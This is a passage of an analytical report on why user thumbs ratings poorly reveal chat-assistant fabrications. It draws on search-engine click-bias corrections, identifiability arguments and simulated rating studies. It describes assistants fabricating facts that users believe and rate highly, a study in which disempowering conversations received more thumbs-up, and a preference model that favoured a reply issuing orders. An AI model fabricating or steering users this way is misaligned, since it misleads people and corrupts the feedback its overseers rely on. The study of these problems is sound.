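|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabrication that the user notices | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Fabrication that the user believes | 4,500 | 0.2% | 9 |
| Justified refusal | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Correct but unwelcome answer | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Sound answer that is slow, long-winded or rude | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Any other sound answer | 78,000 | 0.2% | 156 |
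| **Total** | **100,000** | **0.59%** | **590** |

Of the 590 thumbs-downs, 34 (about 6%) are on fabrications. Those 34 are about 0.7% of the 5,000 fabrications, so the company sees very little of the problem through thumbs-downs. A thumbs-down is also weak evidence of fabrication, because a random sample of 590 answers would contain about 30 fabrications, nearly as many as the thumbs-downs caught.

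If 20% rather than 5% of users who noticed a fabrication pressed the button, fabrications would account for 16% of thumbs-downs, and about 2% of fabrications would receive one. The Google logs give little reason to expect a rate that high, though they record general annoyance rather than the discovery of a false statement.

### Forms that ask for a reason

Companies can ask users why they pressed thumbs-down, and many products do so with a short form. If one of the choices is "not factually correct", the company no longer has to guess whether the user objected to the facts or the tone. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used reports of non-factual answers from ChatGPT's feedback features, together with additional labelled comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4.

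A form like this would produce much better labels in the invented example. Suppose that 10 of the 25 users who pressed thumbs-down over a fabrication also tick "not factually correct", and that 10 other users tick it for sound answers because they disbelieve something true or are annoyed. Half of the ticked reports would then concern fabrications, compared with 6% of all thumbs-downs. But the ticked reports would cover only 10 of the 5,000 fabrications, because some users who notice a fabrication drop out at each extra step.

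How often users explain their ratings varies. In the ChatGPT survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs and 29% had left written comments. In the grammar tool, about half of the dislikes came with a reason. Most of the eBay users who tested the prototype liked the list of ready-made options, and several thought the list made the company more likely to act on their feedback.

Users need to understand the options on a feedback form. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Every form that listed reasons included some about the quality of the output, such as its relevance, accuracy and tone, but some of the wording was obscure, including "being lazy" and "overactive refusal". The researchers also asked 24 eBay employees, including designers and product managers, to evaluate a selection of the forms. These evaluators found it hard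 to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and ordinary users presumably will as well. Some forms accepted only one reason, so a user who got an answer that was both false and rude would have to choose which problem to report.

A clearer form would fix these faults, but it could not give users knowledge they lack. Someone who ticks "not factually correct" is reporting a belief, and people are not very good at telling false answers from true ones. Forms also do little about errors that users discover after rating an answer. Frik and colleagues found that many products did not let users edit or withdraw feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu report the same of ChatGPT, so users of these products cannot take back a thumbs-up they gave too early.

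### Thumbs-up from users who were misled

A form that asks what was wrong with an answer reaches only users who think something was wrong. *Who's in Charge?*, the largest published analysis of chat ratings, suggests that some users give good ratings to conversations that may be bad for them. The paper, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort someone's picture of reality, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values.

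For this part of the study, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated Claude.ai interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. A language model classified each one, and the researchers compared the share of thumbs-up in each class with the overall share of about 80%. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall sample. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so the popularity of topics such as relationship advice does not fully explain it.

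The researchers then looked at conversations in which harm seemed to have occurred. Ratings were again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant, but substantially below it when users appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on judgements that were not theirs. The researchers attribute the low ratings to the regret that users often expressed in those conversations. Users seem to have rated harmful conversations lower only when they recognised the harm.

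This closely fits the problem with fabrications, but the study did not measure that problem because it did not check whether the assistant's factual claims were true. An invented tribunal decision in an otherwise ordinary conversation about tax might not count as distorted reality. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The sample contains only people who chose to rate.

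The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, would favour disempowering replies as users appeared to. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured or disfavoured disempowering replies, their share among the winners should have risen or fallen as the sets grew, but it changed little.

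That is somewhat reassuring, since the raw thumbs ratings would have suggested a clear preference for disempowerment. But Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the test does not show what a model trained on thumbs alone would do. The model could also still score a disempowering reply much higher than an alternative. In one example, an overwhelmed user with a report due asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The model gave 0.838 to a reply that issued orders and −0.139 to one that offered much the same advice but left the decision to the user.

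## How search engines correct for biased clicks

Search companies have much the same problem with clicks that chat companies have with ratings. Clicks are free to collect and come from people with a real need, but users click only some of the results that would have helped them, and the ones they miss are not a random sample. Researchers have worked on this for about two decades, and their methods for learning from voluntary, biased signals are the most developed.

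The alternative is to pay experts to judge how relevant each result is to a search. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026) notes that expert judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and may be inappropriate for private material such as email. Experts also struggle to judge matters of personal taste.

### How the position of a result affects clicks

People pay more attention to search results near the top, so a mediocre page in first place can get more clicks than an excellent one in eighth. This is called position bias. Collecting more data averages out accidental clicks, but it doesn't remove position bias. If users look at the eighth result a fifth as often as the first, they will do so in new data too.

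The standard way to describe this is the examination model, in which a user clicks a result only if she looks at it and finds it relevant. In its simplest form, the chance of looking depends only on the result's position, or rank, and relevance has nothing to do with rank:

P(click) = P(user looks at that rank) × P(result is relevant).

Suppose 30% of the people who type a certain query would find a page useful, so its relevance is 0.3. If the page is at a rank that users look at 20% of the time, out of 100 searches, 20 users look at it and 6 click. In first place, where we can assume everyone looks, it would get 30 clicks. A company that used the click rate as its measure of relevance would underestimate the page's relevance by a factor of five.

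In 14 of the 94 searches without a click, the user looked at the page and didn't want it. In the other 80, the user never saw the page, and 24 of those users would have found it useful. All 94 look the same in the search engine's logs, which makes them hard to interpret.

The attention a search result gets depends on the results above it as well as on its rank. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations of how the clicks changed. A simple decline in attention from rank to rank did not fit the data well. The cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks at the early ranks. Under this model, all users reach the third result if the first two are useless, but only a quarter do if each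 of the first two satisfies half of the people who read it.

The attention a result receives in the cascade model therefore depends on the relevance of the results above it. This makes the model harder to use for correcting clicks because, as Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, estimating the relevance of those earlier results is as hard as learning to rank in the first place. Many correction methods use the simpler model for this reason.

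### Inverse propensity weighting

If users are known to look at a certain rank 20% of the time, a search engine can correct the click count at that rank by dividing it by 0.2. The 6 clicks in the example become 30, the number the page would have received if everyone had looked. Each click counts as five, one for the user who clicked and four for users who would have clicked but never saw the page.

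The propensity here is the chance that a user looks at a result, and it corresponds to the rating propensity for chat answers. Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed click more heavily the less likely it was to be observed. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) shows how to train a ranking system this way and proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

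The core of the proof is short. For one user and one result, let r be 1 if she would find the result relevant and 0 if not. Let o be 1 if she looks at it and 0 if not, and let q be the probability that she looks. She clicks only if both o and r are 1, so the click equals o × r, and the weighted click is o × r / q. On average, o equals q, so

E[o × r / q] = (q / q) × r = r.

The estimate for any single user is usually wrong. If q = 0.2 and the result is relevant, the estimate is 0 four times out of five and 5 the rest of the time. These values average to 1, so the errors cancel out over many searches.

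Joachims and colleagues wanted to know how good a new ranking would be without showing it to anyone. They measured this by adding up the ranks at which it placed the relevant results, so a lower total was better. Because they did not know all the relevant results, they added up the ranks of the clicked ones instead, dividing each rank by the propensity of the click. This total is also correct on average, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The calculation uses only clicked results, so the company never has to work out why the others got no click.

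*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) lists three of the proof's assumptions: the examination model describes users correctly, the propensities are known, and none of them is zero. If nobody looks at the fiftieth result, it gets no clicks, and no weight can turn zero clicks into an estimate of relevance. Joachims and colleagues also require that the propensities depend only on things the company can observe. This requirement, which is closely related to the condition that ratings be missing at random, holds in the simple examination model because the company logs the rank of every result.

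Small mistakes about the propensities are tolerable, but their direction matters. According to the formula in *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), the error that remains for each relevant result is proportional to the true propensity minus the assumed one, divided by the assumed one. If the true value is 0.2 and the company assumes 0.4, the 6 clicks count as 15, half of what they should. If it assumes 0.1, they count as 60, double what they should. Joachims and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in simulations, where overestimating small propensities still gave better rankings than no correction, but underestimating them could do harm.

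Very small propensities make relevance estimates unreliable, even when the company knows the propensities exactly. Suppose users look at a result 1% of the time and its relevance is again 0.3. In 100 searches, there is a 74% chance that nobody clicks, which makes the estimated relevance zero. If one person clicks, that click counts as 100, and the estimated relevance is 1. The estimate is correct on average but too noisy to be useful until the company has far more data. A common remedy, called clipping, is to raise all propensities below some threshold to that threshold. This introduces some bias but makes the estimates much steadier.

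In the simulations, training on uncorrected clicks worked better than the weighted method when there were few clicks. But it hardly improved with more data, while the weighted method approached the quality of a system trained on complete expert labels.

### Swapping results to measure attention

A search company can run an experiment to measure how often users look at each rank. For some users, it swaps two results, such as the first and the fifth, before showing them. It then compares how often people click the same page in each position. The page is equally relevant in both, so any difference must come from attention. If the page gets 30 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 6 in fifth, users look at the fifth rank 0.2 times as often as the first.

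This gives only the ratio between two propensities, but that is enough, because multiplying all the propensities by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. The company also needs relatively few ratios, because under the simple model, one propensity for each rank applies to every query and page.

Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the system swapped the top result with the result at a randomly chosen rank, down to the 21st. The lowest propensity they estimated was about 12% of the propensity for first place. They then trained a ranking system on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use.

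To evaluate it, they mixed results from two systems into one list and checked which system's results got more clicks. The corrected system beat the existing hand-tuned one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a system trained on the same clicks without correction, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that a simple correction can work outside a simulation, although they again measured success by clicks.

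Swapping makes results worse for users in the experiment, so companies randomise only a small share of their live traffic, as Wang, Golbandi and colleagues note in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) proposed avoiding this disruption by using existing logs. Companies often run several ranking systems at once to compare them, and these place the same page at different ranks, so the logs already contain something like a swap.

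If a page always appears at the same rank, no amount of click data can show what share of users look at it and what share of those find it relevant. Six clicks per 100 searches could mean that 20% of users look and 30% of those find the page relevant, or that 60% look and 10% of those find it relevant. Hager proves that similar pages shown at different ranks can sometimes substitute for the same page shown at different ranks, but concludes that deliberately swapping pages between ranks remains essential in many practical settings.

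### Clicks that users give out of trust

People also click results because they trust the search engine to put good ones at the top. The simple examination model leaves out this trust bias, since it assumes that everyone who looks at a result judges it reliably. Trust bias mostly makes users click irrelevant results, whereas position bias makes them miss relevant ones.

Agarwal and colleagues modelled this by separating whether a result is relevant from whether a user perceives it as relevant. If g is the result's relevance, then at rank k

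P(click) = P(look) × [a × g + b × (1 − g)],

where a is the chance that a user who looks at a relevant result clicks it, and b is the chance that a user who looks at an irrelevant result clicks it anyway. Both may vary with rank.

They estimated these values from two weeks of Gmail and Google Drive search logs, which contained millions of queries. Once users had looked at a relevant result, they clicked it almost equally often at all five of the top ranks, but they clicked irrelevant results far more often near the top. Vardasbi and colleagues summarise this pattern with a formula in which a falls only from 98% at the first rank to 94% at the fifth, while b falls to 20% of its first-rank value.

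Vardasbi and colleagues then proved that, except in very special cases, no inverse propensity weighting can correct for trust bias. Suppose everyone looks at the first result, and users click it 98% of the time if it is relevant and 35% if it is not. An irrelevant page in first place gets 35 clicks per 100 searches, and dividing 35 by any number cannot produce the page's true score of zero.

The solution is to subtract the clicks that an irrelevant page would get before dividing. If 100 users see a page with a relevance of 0.3 in first place, it gets about 54 clicks, 29 from the 30 users for whom it is relevant (98%) and 25 from the other 70 (35%). A page relevant to none of them would get 35 clicks, and subtracting those leaves 19. Dividing 19 by 0.63, the difference between 98% and 35%, gives 30, the number of users for whom the page is relevant.

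This correction stops working if users are equally likely to click relevant and irrelevant results, because the clicks then contain no information about relevance. If users are more likely to click irrelevant results, each click is evidence that the result is irrelevant. The same can happen with chat ratings if users like the fabrications they believe.

Swaps alone cannot reveal the trust parameters, because when a page gets fewer clicks lower down, users may have looked at it less or trusted it less. Agarwal and colleagues instead used an algorithm that alternates between estimating which results were relevant and estimating how users behave. They corrected for trust by changing the weight of each click without subtracting anything, and the later proof shows that this leaves some bias. Their method still raised the share of searches that ended in a click in a live Gmail test with about 100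 million queries for each version. The increase was 0.33% relative to a version that used only propensities from swaps, a small but statistically significant gain.

A confident tone might affect readers of a chat answer the way a high rank affects people searching their email. This is only an analogy, since these studies measured clicks on emails and files, not belief in an assistant's claims. But a taxpayer who gives a thumbs-up to an invented tribunal decision because it sounds authoritative is like a user who clicks an irrelevant email because it came first. Both rely on a cue from the system instead of their own judgement. If the analogy holds, counting rare thumbs-downs more heavily would not be enough, and a company would also have to subtract the approval due to tone.

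The analogy is limited because a search engine can move a page from first to fifth place without changing its text, while an assistant's tone is part of the answer. A company could present the same claim in confident and hesitant wording, much as Warren and colleagues attached high or low confidence indications to the same answers. The company would then know how much confident wording raises ratings on average, but not which confident answers were false.

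### The test on Baidu's search logs

Much of the support for these corrections comes from simulations. Researchers take search results that experts have labelled, generate artificial clicks with a model of user behaviour and check whether a correction recovers the expert labels. A correction has an obvious advantage if it relies on the same model that generated the clicks. Hager warns that methods can end up fitted to a simulator's assumptions rather than to real behaviour.

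The Chinese search company Baidu made a tougher test possible by releasing data on more than 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022, along with expert judgements for about 7,000 queries. The team that published the data tested four corrections and found that none clearly beat training on raw clicks. But the team took its propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content. A random ordering of the results scored higher than any of the team's models.

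Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the test more carefully. They removed the placeholders, trained on about 1.8 million sessions and estimated position bias in four ways. The estimates were broadly consistent and showed attention concentrated at the top of the page, so the methods had a bias to correct. They then compared six correction methods against the same kinds of training on uncorrected clicks.

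The six included two versions of inverse propensity weighting, one that scores each result separately and one that scores a whole list together. Others learned attention and relevance at the same time. The two-tower model, for example, has one component for the effect of position and another for the relevance of the text, and combines them to predict clicks.

The researchers measured how well the models predicted clicks and how well they ranked results for 6,985 queries for which experts had graded each result from 0 to 4. The ranking score adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving more weight to those placed higher. Every correction improved click prediction where the researchers could measure it, but the ranking scores barely changed. The table shows the ranking scores for models that used text features from the researchers' own language model.

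| How the system ranks results | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---:|---|
| Trained to score each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (regression-based estimation) |
| Trained to score the list together | 7.84 | 7.89 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.89 (dual learning) |
| Trained on pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |
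| Random order | 6.69 | – |
| BM25, without training on clicks | 9.54 | – |

Whether a model scored results separately, together or in pairs mattered far more than whether the clicks had been corrected. The most surprising result was that BM25, an old formula that ranks pages by how well their words match the query and learns nothing from clicks, beat every click-trained model. When the researchers trained models on clicks with BM25 scores as an input, the best score was 7.81, so training on clicks had made the rankings worse by the experts' standard.

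Hager and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on the clicks, and found that a model could get better at predicting clicks while getting worse at ranking. When each result was scored separately, inverse propensity weighting reduced the error in predicting clicks from 0.227 to 0.222, but lowered the ranking score from 7.25 to 6.30, which is worse than a random order.

There are several possible explanations, and the data are not enough to choose between them. The models learned from results in the top ten, while the experts graded pages from the top thousand, many of them presumably much less relevant. Only about 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Real users may also behave in more complicated ways than the simple examination model allows. The researchers stress that their findings apply only to this dataset and that they corrected only for position.

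Another possibility is that users and experts disagree about what is relevant, in which case the experts are not necessarily right. Someone who clicks a page that an expert considers irrelevant may know better than the expert what she was looking for. Hager suggests that for some purposes, researchers should judge click-based systems by whether they satisfy users, without treating clicks as a substitute for expert judgement.

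That defence does not work for fabrications. A taxpayer may be the best judge of whether an answer was useful to him, but his satisfaction does not show whether a tribunal decision exists. If a reward model became better at predicting thumbs-downs, that alone would not show that it had become better at recognising false statements. The company would have to test the reward model's scores on answers whose accuracy it had checked independently.

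Later work has improved the Baidu results somewhat. *RewardRank* (2025) describes a method that learns from whether users clicked anything in a list. The method scored 8.42, above the 8.23 of the best click-trained model in the table but still well below BM25. In his thesis, Hager tested ten click models and found that some that included more of users' behaviour, such as what they do after a click, ranked results better than the two-tower model. But the models that predicted clicks best still did not rank results best.

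Other researchers have let the propensities vary. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) estimates them for each query, and *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) lets them differ between users. Both changes would make sense for chat, where some topics attract more ratings than others and a few people supply many of the ratings. But *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) says existing corrections often rely on simplified assumptions that may not fully capture how people behave.

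### What does not carry over to chat

Hager ends his thesis by comparing biased clicks with the thumbs ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. He thinks OpenAI mistakenly treated the ratings as the truth rather than as a flawed signal. He recommends asking what users can see when they give feedback and how the presentation affects that feedback. These questions apply to chat as much as to search, but the methods for answering them depend on features of a results page that a chat window lacks.

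An assistant usually shows a single answer instead of a ranked list, so there are no positions to swap. Swaps are useful in search because rank strongly affects attention but has no effect on what the page contains. A chat company can similarly vary features such as the size of the thumbs buttons or when they appear. This would show how the design affects the number of ratings, but not how likely users are to recognise a particular fabrication, which depends on the answer and on what the reader knows.

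Like search results, the claims in a long answer appear in order, and a reader may pay less attention to the twelfth sentence than to the first. But a thumbs-down applies to the whole answer, whereas a search click is on a single result.

Search engines also show the same page to many people, often at different ranks. An assistant writes most answers afresh, so the same fabrication may never appear twice. The method that Joachims and colleagues developed can still learn from queries that occur only once, provided that the propensities are already known, but learning the propensities is difficult for fabrications. Search engines can combine swaps from unrelated queries because, in the simple model, all results at the fifth rank have the same chance of being seen. Fabrications have no comparable property that a company could log. Two invented decisions in answers with the same length, subject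 and tone may differ greatly in how easy they are to recognise.

Ratings have one advantage over clicks, because the company knows whether a user rated an answer, whereas a search engine can't tell whether a user ignored a result or never saw it. Joachims and colleagues note that this makes propensities much easier to estimate for star ratings of films. With fabrications, however, the company still can't tell whether a user who left an answer unrated recognised the fabrication or believed it.

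The propensity to report a fabrication depends heavily on how visible the error is, whereas in the simple examination model, the chance that a user looks at the fifth result does not depend on what is wrong with it. An invented function is far more visible than an invented drug interaction. To weight these reports correctly, the company would need to know how visible each error was, and it would usually have to find the error first. If no user ever recognises a fabrication, the chance that anyone reports it as false is zero, so there are no reports for inverse propensity weighting to count more heavily.

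## Whether missing ratings can be corrected without knowing the truth

Inverse propensity weighting requires known propensities, which here means how often users report fabrications. A chat company can't measure this by swapping results, so it would have to work it out from the ratings themselves or find it somewhere else.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and users press thumbs-down on 100 of them. To make the problem as easy as possible, assume that users flag only fabrications. The table describes two situations that could produce these ratings.

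| | World A | World B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of answers containing a fabrication | 4% | 20% |
| Number of fabrications | 400 | 2,000 |
| Share of fabrications that users flag | 25% | 5% |
| Thumbs-downs | 100 | 100 |
| Fabrications among the 9,900 unrated answers | 300 | 1,900 |

If the company knew the flagging rate, it could divide the 100 thumbs-downs by that rate to get the right total, which is 400 at a rate of 0.25 and 2,000 at a rate of 0.05. But it sees 100 thumbs-downs and 9,900 unrated answers in both cases, so it can't tell which rate is correct.

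A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the kind available would narrow it to a single value. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that identifiability always depends on explicit assumptions. In their example, a company evaluates its assistant only with an AI judge biased towards long answers. Judging more answers makes the biased estimate more precise, but no closer to what users want.

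The share of fabrications in the two worlds has the same problem. With 10 million answers, there would be 100,000 thumbs-downs in each world. The company would know very precisely that the share of fabrications multiplied by the flagging rate is 1%, but it could conclude only that at least 1% of answers contain a fabrication.

Logging more about each answer, such as its subject and length, doesn't solve this. Answers about tax law may get few thumbs-downs because they contain few fabrications or because users rarely catch them. Statisticians know this problem from medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones they have missed. If x stands for everything the company logs about an answer, then

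P(flagged | x) = P(fabricated | x) × P(flagged | fabricated, x).

The company can estimate only the left-hand side. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) write in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that splitting it into the two factors is "clearly impossible in general". Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a model in which every positive case has a label can fit such data perfectly. In such a model of the 10,000 answers, users flagged every fabrication and all 9,900 unrated answers were sound.

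Researchers address this problem by adding assumptions. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that both factors follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They prove that the data then determine both curves, but not which curve belongs to which factor. A company in World A would still have to decide whether 4% of answers were fabrications and users flagged 25% of them, or 25% were fabrications and users flagged 4% of them. The result also depends on the curves being logistic. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) warns that different models of data missing not at random can fit the observed data equally well and still imply quite different things about the missing data.

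Bekker and Davis suggest looking for cases that are certain to be positive. In their example of sorting web pages into commercial and non-commercial ones, any page with a "buy" button is commercial. The share of such pages that are labelled then gives the labelling rate for similar pages. A chat company could try this with answers that cite a tribunal that has never existed, which are certain to be fabrications. If users flagged 25% of them, the company could assume that users flag 25% of all fabrications about tax law. But a non-existent tribunal is probably easier to spot than an invented decision by a real one, so the company would overestimate the flagging rate and undercount the fabrications. Evidence that makes a fabrication obvious to the company will often make it easier for users to notice too.

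### Fabrications that nobody reports

Suppose the company learns the true flagging rate for every kind of fabrication. Out of 1,000 fabrications, 200 are noticeable, and users flag 10% of those. Users never notice the other 800. The company receives 20 thumbs-downs, divides by 0.1 and gets an estimate of 200, which misses the other 800 even though the weighting is correct.

If the company also knew from another source that there were 1,000 fabrications, it could count each thumbs-down as 50 instead of 10. The total would be right, but the reward model would still train on the same 20 examples, all of them noticeable. It would learn about the 800 unnoticeable fabrications only if they resembled those 20.

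A flagging rate slightly above zero is not much better, because very small propensities make the weighting noisy. If users flagged one in 10,000 hard-to-spot fabrications, any quirk of the first flagged answer, such as an unusual layout, would heavily influence training.

### The Cisco test on simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan worked on an easier problem, estimating the overall share of good answers without finding out which ones were good. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four AI answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. They took 5,000 prompts at random and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics and discarded almost half because they fitted none. Of the 10,232 answers left, 62.5% were good.

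The researchers then hid the scores and simulated users. Depending on the topic, these users rated 2% to 12% of the good answers and rated bad answers 1 to 10 times as often. Overall, they rated 16.7% of answers, and most of the ratings were thumbs-downs. The table shows how close several methods came to the true share.

| How the method treats missing ratings | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
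|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores them | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse propensity weighting, with one rating rate per topic | 37.9% | – |
| Bayesian model, with one rating rate per topic | 36.4% | 33–40% |
| Bayesian model, with separate rates for good and bad answers that are the same in every topic | 84.7% | 83–86% |
| Bayesian model, with separate rates in each topic and little prior information | 30.0% | 14–53% |
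| Bayesian model, with separate rates in each topic and informative priors | 54.8% | 38–72% |
| **True share** | **62.5%** | |

Inverse propensity weighting helped only a little because it used the average rating rate in each topic. This corrects for people rating coding answers more often than poems, for example, but not for dissatisfied people rating more often than satisfied ones within the same topic.

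To correct for that, the company needs to know three things about each topic: the share of good answers, how often users rate good answers, and how often they rate bad ones. It has only two counts, the thumbs-ups and the thumbs-downs. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, 40 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs. All three rows below fit these counts exactly.

| Share of good answers | Share of good answers rated | Share of bad answers rated |
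|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 5% | 30% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 16% | 8% |

In the first row, 5% of the 800 good answers is 40, and 30% of the 200 bad answers is 60. With suitable rating rates, any share of good answers from 4% to 94% fits these counts. Adding topics does not help, because each one adds two counts and three unknowns.

One of the models avoids this by assuming that the two rating rates are the same in every topic, which leaves enough counts to determine every unknown. But the simulated rates varied between topics, and the model's estimate was 22 percentage points too high. Its interval was also very narrow, so a company relying on it would have been confident in a wrong answer.

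The most accurate model used priors, which are assumptions made before looking at the data about which values are plausible. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that users rate roughly 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, and they allowed a fairly wide margin around both numbers. They made no comparable assumption about the share of good answers. The resulting estimate was still almost 8 points too low, but the interval contained the true value, as it did in all 50 repetitions with new simulated users. The intervals were typically about 40 points wide.

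These priors matched the simulation well. The simulator drew the rating rate for good answers evenly from 2% to 12%, which averages 7%. But the error stayed within 13 points when the researchers kept the same priors and changed the maximum difference between rating rates from 10-fold to 3-fold or 30-fold. When good and bad answers were equally likely to be rated, however, the model with these priors was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 points when the missing ratings were ignored.

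Morandi and Viswanathan say that a real company can take the priors from its own feedback dashboard, but a dashboard shows how many of all answers received a thumbs-up, not how many of the good ones did. To estimate how often users rate good and bad answers, the company has to guess what share of its answers are good. The researchers suggest assuming 50%. If 5% of all answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, this implies that users rate 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The researchers argue that the guess does little harm because the priors are wide. If the true share were between 30% and 70%, users would rate between 7% and 17% of good answers, and the priors roughly allow for that.

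This argument is weaker for fabrications, because the plausible range of fabrication rates is much wider in relative terms. If users flag 0.1% of answers as false, a fabrication rate of 1% means they report one fabrication in ten, and a rate of 10% means one in a hundred. A prior wide enough to include both would leave the company almost as uncertain as before.

The test was also easier than the real problem in other ways. The simulated ratings were always correct, so a user who rated a bad answer never gave it a thumbs-up. The feedback rate was 16.7%, far above the roughly 0.6% of turns that Nam and colleagues found in Google's coding assistant. At 0.6%, a topic with 500 answers would have about three ratings. The test counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it highly, and those scores are closer to a measure of general satisfaction than of truth. A well-written answer containing an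 invented citation could easily have counted as good.

### Satisfied customers who rate more

A company that takes its priors from elsewhere can get even the direction of the bias wrong. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) analysed 8,880 customer support conversations at a consumer goods company, some with a chatbot and some by phone. Customers had rated 537 of them, or 6%. GPT-4.1 estimated the customer's satisfaction from each transcript on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.62 for rated conversations and 2.91 for the rest, so satisfied customers seem to have been more likely to leave a rating.

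Morandi and Viswanathan assume the opposite. In the example with 40 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs, a company that believed dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to rate would raise its estimate of the share of good answers from 40% to about 63%. If satisfied users were really twice as likely to rate, as in the last row, the true figure would be 25%, and the correction would have made the estimate less accurate.

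GPT-4.1's estimates do not reliably measure the gap. When customers had left a rating in the chat, the estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.65. Hong and Potteiger could not check the estimates for customers who had left no rating, so they caution that the size of the gap is uncertain.

In 39 conversations, GPT-4.1's estimate of the customer's satisfaction was at least two points too high. The researchers found that in 23 of these, the assistant had been polite and fluent throughout but had left the customer's task partly undone. One customer asked where to buy a product, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. GPT-4.1 estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. A confident fabrication is also fluent, and the user may not complain about it in the transcript, so a language model used to fill in missing ratings this way would probably rate it highly.

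### Four hidden groups of users

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method meant to correct a reward model itself and not just an average. It uses things users do anyway, such as copying an answer. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but not copying is ambiguous, because people often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed.

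The method assumes that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act. These two conditions divide cases into four hidden groups. The table shows their sizes if 60% of users like a certain kind of answer, 50% are inclined to act, and the two are unrelated.

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Copies it | Share of all cases | Share of cases without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
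| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% | – |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 20% | 2/7 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 30% | 3/7 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20% | 2/7 |

ImplicitRM trains two models together. The reward model estimates the probability p that a user likes an answer, and the other model estimates the probability t that she is inclined to act. Both models are trained to make the observed pattern of copies as probable as possible. The method cannot do this directly because the groups are hidden, so it alternates between two steps. It first uses the current p and t to estimate how likely each case is to belong to each group, then adjusts both models to fit those estimates.

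For the reward model, the second step means minimising

loss = −[w × log(p) + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)],

where w is the current estimate of the probability that the user liked the answer. If she copied it, w is 1. If she didn't, w is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt), using the values of p and t from the first step. In the example this is 3/7, so training treats an uncopied answer as 3/7 liked and 4/7 disliked. A simpler method would treat it as entirely disliked.

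Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss the company would calculate if it knew what every user thought. But the theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities are already correct. These probabilities are calculated from p and t, and the reward model is meant to estimate p.

A short calculation shows why this assumption is so important. Users copy 30% of the answers in the example. If the method currently estimates p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the average value of w over all cases is

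0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

so the next version of the reward model will again estimate 0.6. If it instead starts from p = 0.5 and t = 0.6, w is 2/7 for the uncopied answers, and the average is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5.

The method then stays at 0.5. It likewise keeps any pair of values whose product is 0.3, apart from the effect of a small smoothing constant in the published formula. This is the same ambiguity as in the two worlds. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes it in patient records, where a low chance of disease and a low chance of diagnosis explain a missing diagnosis equally well.

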